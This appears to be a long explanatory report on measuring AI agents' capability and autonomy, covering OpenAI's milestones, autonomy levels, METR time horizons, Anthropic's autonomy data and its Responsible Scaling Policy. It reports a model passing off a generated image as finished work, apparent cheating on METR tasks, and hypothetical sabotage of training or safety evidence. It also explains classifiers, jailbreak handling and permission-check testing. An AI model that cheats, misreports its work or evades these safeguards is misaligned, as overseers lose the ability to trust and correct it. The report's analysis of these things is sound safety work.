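One likely reason for the mismatch is that some work is much easier to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so a model can find its mistakes and try again. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failed projects to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when it involves moving images or interactive software. AI evaluators have similar trouble. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9% of the projects from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, which an evaluator discovered only by opening the crude 3D model.

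The index also casts doubt on "several days" as a measure of how advanced an agent is. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. Agents could do some coding and digital art in minutes where a person would need hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. So an agent that works for days on one kind of job may fail a short job of another kind.

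Even a perfect score would not show that an AI system had reached stage 5, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or talking with a client, and most organizations depend on both.

### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI's more recent milestones are jobs that AI should be able to do by set dates. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman preferred defining the second goal to trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his warning that "we may totally fail at this goal".

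On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the first goal met. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition uses the same length of work as stage 3, but in a field that produces stage-4 results. It is much narrower than either stage because it covers only one profession.

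Some of OpenAI's evidence measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were active for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the research organization, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had grown too. Heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents helpful, but it doesn't establish that an agent can do an intern's job.

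The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents' tasks succeeded and found that, among tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, the success rate generally rose between January and July. However, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits a definition that includes human direction, since interns also need help, but not Bloomberg's description of stage 3 if that means working for several days unaided.

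Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, formed a similar impression of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the research intern he had wanted. After using more than 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on the model, Latent Space compared its work to a junior AI engineer's. The model started and stopped experiments, looked for problems in the data, and often managed 20 to 50 other agents at once. OpenAI had given Latent Space early access and generous usage limits, and the publication described its own projects rather than a controlled test.

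Neither goal is a threshold that requires safeguards; OpenAI deals with the risks of AI self-improvement in a separate safety framework. The automated researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In September 2026, people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. In describing the researcher, OpenAI does not specify how much of that planning the system must take over or how long a task it must handle, though it does give a task length for the intern.

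## Autonomy levels for AI agents

OpenAI's third stage covers every AI agent, whether it asks permission before each step or works for days without contacting the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) separates these cases by the role left to the user, meaning whoever makes the initial request, either a person or another AI agent.

### Five roles for the user

| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent turns to the user | How the user can step in |
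|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | User | Mostly the user; the agent helps on request | Before carrying out anything it suggests | Controls the work throughout |
| 2: Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Frequently, about progress and obstacles | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's work at any time |
| 3: Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Agent | For expertise, preferences and direction | Pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
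| 4: Approver | Agent | Agent | Only for obstacles it can't resolve, such as a missing password, and for consequential actions | Approves, rejects or supplies what is missing |
| 5: Observer | Agent | Agent | Never | Reads the activity log or uses an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. A level 3 agent writing a report might ask what the user wants the report to contain, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's early web-browsing product Operator at level 2. Level 1 is also called "operator", but the level names refer to the user's role.

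Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill, and level 4 for jobs with many small decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions include closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and work so complicated that human intervention would make it worse.

### One bug at five levels

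Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a programmer uses a coding agent to fix the bug. The model, its tools and the shop's code are the same each time.

1. **Operator.** The programmer suspects the payment page, opens the file and asks the agent to explain one function. The agent notices that a second click sends a second payment request, and suggests a line to prevent it. The programmer decides whether to add the line, then runs the tests.
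2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, and the programmer deletes one step and claims another. The agent writes a test that reproduces the double charge while the programmer checks the payment records. When the agent starts rewriting unrelated code, the programmer takes over the file.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and writes the repair, but first asks whether the shop would rather risk an occasional failed payment or an occasional double charge. The programmer answers by message and can request a different repair, but can't edit the agent's code directly.
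4. **Approver.** The agent finds the fault, chooses a repair and tests it without seeking advice. It contacts the programmer twice, once for a password to the payment system and once for permission to update the live website.
5. **Observer.** The agent repairs the code and updates the website. If it lacks a password, it finds another way to test the repair. The programmer can follow the log or shut the agent down, but can't tell it to try something else.

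All five versions could end with the same repair, but they differ in who could catch a bad repair and when. The operator sees each line before it enters the code, the approver has one chance to catch a mistake before it affects customers, and at level 5 a customer may be the first to notice.

### Autonomy certificates

In this example, the model stayed the same and only the developer's design decision changed, which illustrates Feng and colleagues' central claim. They propose recording this decision in an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. An outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company,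 would run its own private tests on the agent before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate for a new tool or environment, because either could change when the agent asks for help.

Certificates could help developers choose agents that work well together. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. Feng and colleagues also want certificates to refine safety frameworks that test whether an agent can complete a dangerous task alone. An agent that can earn its own money unaided and one that needs a single click of approval to do so pose similar risks, but a pass-or-fail test of independence would classify them differently.

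Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and passes if it reaches a chosen success rate, T. If it fails, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches T. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice. It is at level 3 if T is 80% and level 4 if T is 70%.

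Under this test, an agent's autonomy level again depends on its capability. If the developer switches to a better model that succeeds at 82% of tasks alone, the agent rises to level 5 even though nobody has given it more freedom. An equally good agent that must wait for approval would fail the first round because nobody is there to approve its actions. The test therefore measures a mixture of what an agent can do and what its design allows, so a certificate needs evidence about the design.

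### Can a designer choose autonomy freely?

Morris and colleagues tie autonomy more closely to capability. Alongside their levels of AGI, they list six levels of autonomy. For each autonomy level, they give the capability likely to make it workable and examples of the risks it introduces.

| Level | What the AI does | Capability likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Nothing | None | Existing risks only |
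| 1: Tool | Automates minor subtasks under full human control | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | Takes a substantial role when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Works as an equal partner | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI personalities, rapid social change |
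| 4: Expert | Leads, while people guide it or do subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui |
| 5: Agent | Acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

The two schemes use some of the same terms differently. For example, "consultant" refers to the AI in Morris and colleagues' scheme but to the user in Feng and colleagues'. Their top levels also conflict, because a fully autonomous AI in Morris and colleagues' scheme consults people when appropriate, whereas a level 5 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme has no way to consult them. An agent that works alone for a month and then asks one well-judged question could be at level 5 for Morris and colleagues but no higher than level 4 for Feng and colleagues.

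Both papers accept that people may want less autonomy than a system could handle. In Morris and colleagues' example, a driving instructor prefers a car with no automation. The papers disagree more about choosing a higher level. Morris and colleagues write that capability "unlocks" a level, meaning that people could successfully deploy and adopt a system at that level. Feng and colleagues object to frameworks that reserve powerful models for the higher levels, and they treat the level as a choice even when capability is fixed.

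Zheng and colleagues' distinction between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do resolves much of this conflict. A developer can let a poor coding agent make changes without approval, but this won't make its repairs work. An agent's capability and the task limit how much work it can finish alone. Feng and colleagues accept something similar when they confine weak autonomous agents to simple jobs.

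### METR's time horizon

The best-known estimate of this ceiling is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization times skilled professionals on most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve for the chance of success. One way to write such a curve is

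p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the human working time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance at a 40-hour task, an 80% chance at a 10-hour task and a 20% chance at a 160-hour task.

The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

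*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

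Horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR warned in May 2026 that its previous set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added longer tasks. How evaluators treat cheating can affect the estimates even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted its apparent cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

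The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

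Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

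Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The new set also includes work that needs judgment, and models did poorly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

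Figures from real research are also lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. On the curve above, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. The OpenAI figure covers different tasks and may include weaker models, but it suggests that a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks poorly predicts how long an agent can work without help in a real job. Success also varied with the kind of task. The same agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

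A time horizon measures capability rather than autonomy because it describes how hard a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent works or what it may do without asking. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete, so a model with a 40-hour horizon might finish in an afternoon a task that takes a person 40 hours. Its horizon would stay the same if its owner then required it to seek approval for every command.

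### How much autonomy users give

Measuring how much autonomy agents are granted requires looking at how people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. The researchers timed each "turn", from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

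Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, and Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Anthropic acknowledges that comparing the time horizon with how long the agent works can't establish the size of the gap, because the time horizon measures how long tasks take humans.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop checking every step and instead watch for problems.

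A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, excluding Claude Code. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic can't see any checks its customers carry out later.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each new model, so greater capability is probably not the only cause of greater autonomy. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the product and trying more ambitious work. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people giving better agents more freedom, but the staff were also gaining experience during those months.

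Since then, Anthropic has raised the default level of autonomy. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 an automated check, rather than the user, would review each action in new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users were already moving in this direction, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Those customers may have been more productive to begin with, but this figure gives agent developers a commercial reason to choose higher levels. Developers can still choose lower levels, but they risk losing customers to competitors whose agents ask fewer questions.

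### Where the five roles break down

A single product can move between levels within one task. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, which makes the user a consultant, and 12% were to request passwords or other access, which makes the user an approver. In 7% of interruptions by users, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, as a collaborator would. A certificate can allow for this movement because it sets only a maximum level, but users can change that maximum. By June 2026, 62% of users of Claude Code's command-line version had bypassed permissions or told it to stop asking about a type of command. A certificate would therefore need to cover every setting that users can change.

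Experienced users are harder to place in Feng and colleagues' scheme. Someone who approves nothing in advance but interrupts when the agent goes wrong is neither an approver nor an observer, because an observer can't redirect the agent. In the scheme, an agent that asks fewer questions also gives its user fewer controls. But Anthropic's data show that experienced users answer fewer questions and use their controls more.

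Approval can also become a formality, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. They worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. In Anthropic's data, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic got stronger evidence from a coding study with 1,053 hired testers, in which it replaced one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

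The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both kinds of approval would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real programmer, and Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to promote. Even so, a level 4 label is weak evidence that a person is exercising control. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans over taste rather than safety, but they seem to read them, so a few questions about the overall approach may provide more oversight than a hundred about single commands.

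Auto mode doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because the approver is neither the user nor the agent. If the approver blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval.

The user's role is least informative when agents direct other agents. Suppose a person asks a lead agent to rebuild a website and agrees to approve only the final version. The lead agent divides the work among 20 others, edits their plans and sometimes takes over their tasks. Each of the 20 is at level 2 because its user, the lead agent, is a collaborator, yet no person is involved in their work until the end. A certificate for any of them would suggest close supervision without indicating that the supervisor was an AI. To describe human control, a scheme would also have to record the role of the nearest person in the chain.

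One person may also supervise many agents at once. OpenAI reports that its researchers often run coding agents in several simultaneous sessions. If 30 agents each ask for approval every ten minutes, their user receives a request every 20 seconds. Each agent would still be at level 4, the same level as a single agent whose user had ten minutes to consider each request.

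## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Feng and colleagues hoped that autonomy certificates would refine AI developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first of those frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic's policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. Its best-known term, AI Safety Level (ASL), once classified models by how dangerous they were and now describes the protections around them.

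### From a class of model to a set of safeguards

Anthropic modeled the levels in its 2023 policy on biosafety levels, and an ASL could refer either to a model or to the precautions for it. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little practical help beyond what a search engine could. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models still several generations away.

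Assigning a single class to the whole model was awkward, since a model can be dangerous in biology but harmless as an autonomous agent. WHO had a similar problem with its risk groups for microbes. In version 2.0 of its policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic redefined an ASL as only a set of safeguards and used separate "capability thresholds" to determine when each set was required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that this let the company match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model. Each level also had two standards, one for deployment (stopping users from misusing a model) and one for security (stopping thieves from taking its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model). A capability could require a higher standard for one but not the other.

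Version 2.0 also changed the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, where it had previously planned to run tests specified in advance. It extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic also admitted that, under the first policy, it had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design the tests in one area to give the promised margin of warning. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

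In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, in March 2025, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split its threshold for AI research in two, one for doing an entry-level researcher's job and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Models could reach these thresholds in any order, so a single "next level" would have grouped dangers that might arrive years apart. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

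### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, starting with Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was weak evidence that the risk was high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge of a pathogen. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The company uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for this situation, in which it can't show convincingly that the risk is either low or high.

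Under the 2024 burden of proof, this uncertainty was enough to require caution. Unless Anthropic could make the case that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as if the model might be above it. That rule is reasonable when a false alarm means some extra expense and some blocked questions from legitimate biologists, while a missed danger could mean mass deaths. But it also has a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and it concedes that its own uncertainty made for a weak case.

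In 2024 Anthropic had described its planned protections against misuse as four layers:

1. Access controls, which let vetted users such as safety testers work with looser restrictions
2. Classifiers, which are separate AI models that check each request and check the reply as the main model writes it
3. Slower monitoring after the fact, in which a cheap model might scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model
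4. Procedures for finding and quickly fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards

The planned security measures included requiring more than one person to authorize access to the weights, and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

In the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. The argument is plausible, but the change also illustrates a weakness of defining levels by safeguards, since a company can reach a level partly by changing the level's requirements.

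The deployment safeguards also had a large gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that until April 2026, 11 months after activation, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the record-keeping, so nobody could find suspicious conversations without searching the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic thinks someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

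Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This suggests that few contractors openly sought help with weapons, though an AI reviewer could miss a disguised request. While the gap lasted, Anthropic could truthfully call its models ASL-3 on its public products, but the same models had weaker protection elsewhere. An ASL therefore describes a model only in a particular deployment, much as a driving level applies only to the feature in use.

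The protections have reportedly had some successes since then. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

### Why Anthropic stopped defining future levels

Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic said it made the change because capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. For the last point, it cited the research organization RAND, whose own scale of security levels for model weights has a top level meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. RAND considers that level "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined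 ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to reach, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe the protections it already has, as in its *Risk Report* of February 2026. For more capable models, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid". It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, such as that small groups of users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can choose any combination of safeguards that supports the argument.

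Requiring a strong argument is more adaptable than requiring a list of safeguards, particularly when nobody knows which safeguards will work on a future model, but it is harder to check. An outsider can find out whether two people must approve access to a model's weights, but whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and would prefer independent bodies to decide.

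### The four current thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It has four unnumbered thresholds.

| Threshold | What reaches it | Dimension | Unit rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | A system that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Impact, through uplift | Model |
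| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A system that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Impact, through expert performance | Model |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | A system with enough trust, access and ability to act covertly that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Autonomy and impact | Model together with its role and access |
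| Automated research | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or an AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI progress | Performance and impact | Models and the research effort that uses them |

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ in who gets help and how much harm they could do. The threshold for non-novel weapons concerns an individual or small group with ordinary training, while the one for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, trying to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Uplift also has to be measured against a baseline, since a team can already use some AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the system with a world that has only the best models of 2023, so that a new model doesn't look harmless just because its predecessor was nearly as good.

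Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to focus on scarce expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. For example, a model might help a team test many mediocre designs quickly without matching a leading specialist.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do, and the table's heading is "capability or usage threshold". A model used only to answer trivia questions would not meet this threshold, however capable it was, but the same model might if the developer let it write the code that trains its successor. Anthropic is most concerned that models used inside AI companies might tamper with the training of later systems or with the evidence about their safety. Such sabotage need not be deliberate on the model's part.

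Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyber capability. Versions before 3.0 listed it only as an ability under assessment, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed even this without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may think cyberattacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. The current policy's wording is consistent with that, since it reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and leaves other risks to Anthropic's usage rules and other work. Mowshowitz understands the argument but finds the omission odd and thinks developers have to deal with cyber risk in practice. One problem with the omission is that a cyberattack can lead to other catastrophes, for example if hackers steal a model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic's policy does plan for such thefts.

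### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

At each threshold, version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
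| Novel weapons | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and tell policymakers about the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Misalignment | Report on the models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage of this kind |
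| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, and record and analyze all critical AI development | Make a strong argument that covers leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is narrow for non-novel weapons, where it expects to meet its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. The gap is wider for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly RAND's level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic itself promises only protections as strong as ASL-3, which it designed for attackers with modest resources.

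Two commitments to delay development remain. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one past the automated-research threshold) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers the most awkward case, in which several companies are close together in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so.

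Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals it describes as ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programs, who earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it typically grades its own progress on the roadmap.

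### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public pledge not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 removed that language. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

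Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected this reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself in advance. Williams and Freund found the same escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The much broader second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The old pledge was therefore weaker than its most prominent wording suggested, though people who read only that wording had reason to feel misled.

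Anthropic's main defense is that one developer cannot contain the risk alone. If it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, so the total risk might rise. This argument assumes that competitors would continue and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its own models add. But competitors might respond to a pause by becoming more cautious, or Anthropic's progress might push them to go faster. The company admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

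Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, but their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative". Their main concern is that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A pause would also have been a believable warning to the world because it would have been costly. A report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and then justifies the release would attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's example without copying its new disclosures.

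They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which they had already thought unlikely. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they prefer. The old policy had also given Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

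The collective problem does not explain every omission, however. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have put it at much of a disadvantage to competitors. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for regulation more actively than it does.

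Mowshowitz later objected to thresholds in general. If a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Mowshowitz would expect Anthropic or any other leading developer to change the threshold or find a way around it. Mowshowitz also expects them to act on an obvious danger that fell just short of a threshold. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026, and its novel-weapons threshold in May. It gave a reason for each revision, and early definitions of a new danger are bound to need correction. But frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is correcting a definition or weakening a commitment.

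### How Anthropic rates the remaining risk

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published periodic Risk Reports. A threshold concerns what models can do, while a risk rating estimates the danger that remains after safeguards, so either can change without the other. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security specialist's reading of the report (2026), notes that two of four ratings had worsened since February, though neither rose above "low". The rating for non-novel weapons worsened without any new capability, because a newly discovered gap in the classifiers meant that the February rating had been too favorable.

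Anthropic still treats the non-novel threshold as a reason for ASL-3 protections. In February it had "substantial uncertainty" about whether its models had definitively passed such thresholds. Its August ratings for novel weapons and automated research did not change, though it became less confident in the automated-research rating. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

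The other rating that worsened was for misalignment, which went from "very low" to "low". This assessment grew out of Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, who noted that the policy had until then come into force mainly against misuse by people. It is also the most formal of Anthropic's risk arguments, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and calls "Model 2". As Mowshowitz describes it, the report divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown and present across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown and confined to particular contexts. For each kind,

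risk = P × H × U,

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Suppose P is 2%, H is 100 units and safeguards would stop three-quarters of the harm. The risk is 0.02 × 100 × 0.25, or 0.5 units. The total is the sum for the three kinds.

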